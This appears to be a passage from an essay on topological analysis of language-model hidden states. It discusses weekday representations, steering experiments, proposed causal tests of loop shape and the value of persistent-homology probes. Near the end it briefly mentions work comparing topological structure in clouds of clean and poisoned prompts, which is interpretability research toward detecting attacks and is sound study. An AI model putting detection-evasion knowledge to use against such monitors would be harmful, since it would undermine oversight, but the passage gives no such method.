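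It is also unclear whether the space between the weekdays' hidden states represents anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it represents the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved a weekday's hidden state up to halfway towards the next day's, then checked what hour the model predicted for an event. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large move in a direction linked to early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

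Even when a prompt was evenly split between two days, its hidden state usually stayed in line with one of them rather than falling in the gap between them, though it moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring.

A barcode could help distinguish those two possibilities. On a circle of radius 1, seven tight clusters form a loop at a threshold of about 0.87, the distance between neighbouring clusters, while 700 evenly spaced points form one at about 0.009. But a feature that ignores scale, such as the loop's lifetime relative to the diameter, would make uncertainty easy to miss by discarding the change in scale that accompanied it.

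### What causal evidence would require

Engels and colleagues moved individual hidden states to new places on the circle but left the circle intact. Their experiment is good evidence that the models use a state's position in the circle's plane, but it doesn't show that the positions need to form a loop.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, come closer to testing shape. They moved a hidden state from one day of the week to another, such as Tuesday to Friday, along two paths. When they followed a curve through the days in between, the model's most likely answer also passed through those days, but along a straight line the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours.

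The two paths have the same endpoints, so the route matters. But the states along them also differ in linear content, because only the curve passes through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday. Gupta and colleagues found that the answers changed smoothly when they steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, but in steps when they steered at layer 2.

A causal test of topology would have to change the loop while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the hidden states of many prompts lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A researcher could move some inwards and others outwards until they evenly fill a disc of radius √2. This would remove the long-lived loop but keep the mean and the variance in every direction the same. The researcher would then check whether the model's answers changed more than after equally large moves that preserved the loop.

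Even this would change some linear content. If every prompt kept its angle, the average position of the prompts in the right half would be 0.600 from the centre instead of 0.637, so the left and right halves would be slightly easier to confuse. The average distance from the centre and the average squared distance can both stay at 1 only if every prompt stays at distance 1. The researcher would have to move the prompts in other ways too, or accept an approximate match.

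A more basic problem is that a model normally processes each prompt separately. The position of a prompt's own hidden state can affect the answer, but the loop formed by the cloud can't, because the other prompts play no part in the computation.

Tokens within a prompt interact through attention, so the arrangement of their hidden states could affect the model's behaviour. To test this, a researcher could move a question's token states until they formed a loop, while keeping their average and the outputs of selected linear probes fixed. If the model then produced clarifying questions more often, the arrangement would be a plausible cause. But attention depends on learned projections of the token states, while a barcode is computed from distances between the full states, so the researcher would also need to check what had changed in those projections.

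No one appears to have published either test. TIPS uses topology only to choose the examples for its steering vector, and Fay and colleagues don't intervene on the shapes they find. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, notes that most such research intervenes on linear representations and that non-linear features have been studied much less.

### The case for studying shape

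Topological probes can be useful without a causal claim. Fay and colleagues argue that barcodes can be compared directly across models because they don't depend on coordinates, whereas sparse autoencoder features are tied to a particular model's weights.

This argument works for rotation but not for stretching. Two models could hold the same content at different scales and have different barcodes, so different barcodes do not necessarily mean different content. Rescaling each cloud to have equal variance in every direction would help, but it would also magnify directions that contain mostly noise.

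In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) link topology to behaviour theoretically. They prove that, under broad mathematical conditions, the probabilities in a model's responses contain enough information to reconstruct the space of its input tokens up to a homeomorphism, a reversible continuous deformation that doesn't tear the space or glue parts of it together. They tested the method on Llemma-7B, which has 32,016 tokens. It recovered the main differences in local dimension between tokens, with some bias. They left other topological properties for future work.

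Their theorem is about input embeddings, so it doesn't show that the shape of later hidden states affects behaviour. A homeomorphism preserves the holes in a space but can change the lengths of the bars, so they are also wrong to say that it preserves persistent homology. Stretching the square, for example, is a homeomorphism that changed the bars' lengths. Most topological probes depend on those lengths.

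The strongest argument for studying shape may be that it can reveal structure nobody thought to label. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard they were to split into simpler parts, without looking specifically for calendar concepts. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They didn't use persistent homology, but using it to search for long-lived loops could work in a similar way.

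The researchers still had to look at the words behind the points to learn what the circles represented. Fay and colleagues don't attempt this for the loops in their clouds of clean and poisoned prompts. Reading the prompts on the longest loops would be an easy first step and might show whether those loops reflect the attacks or just the topics of the passages.
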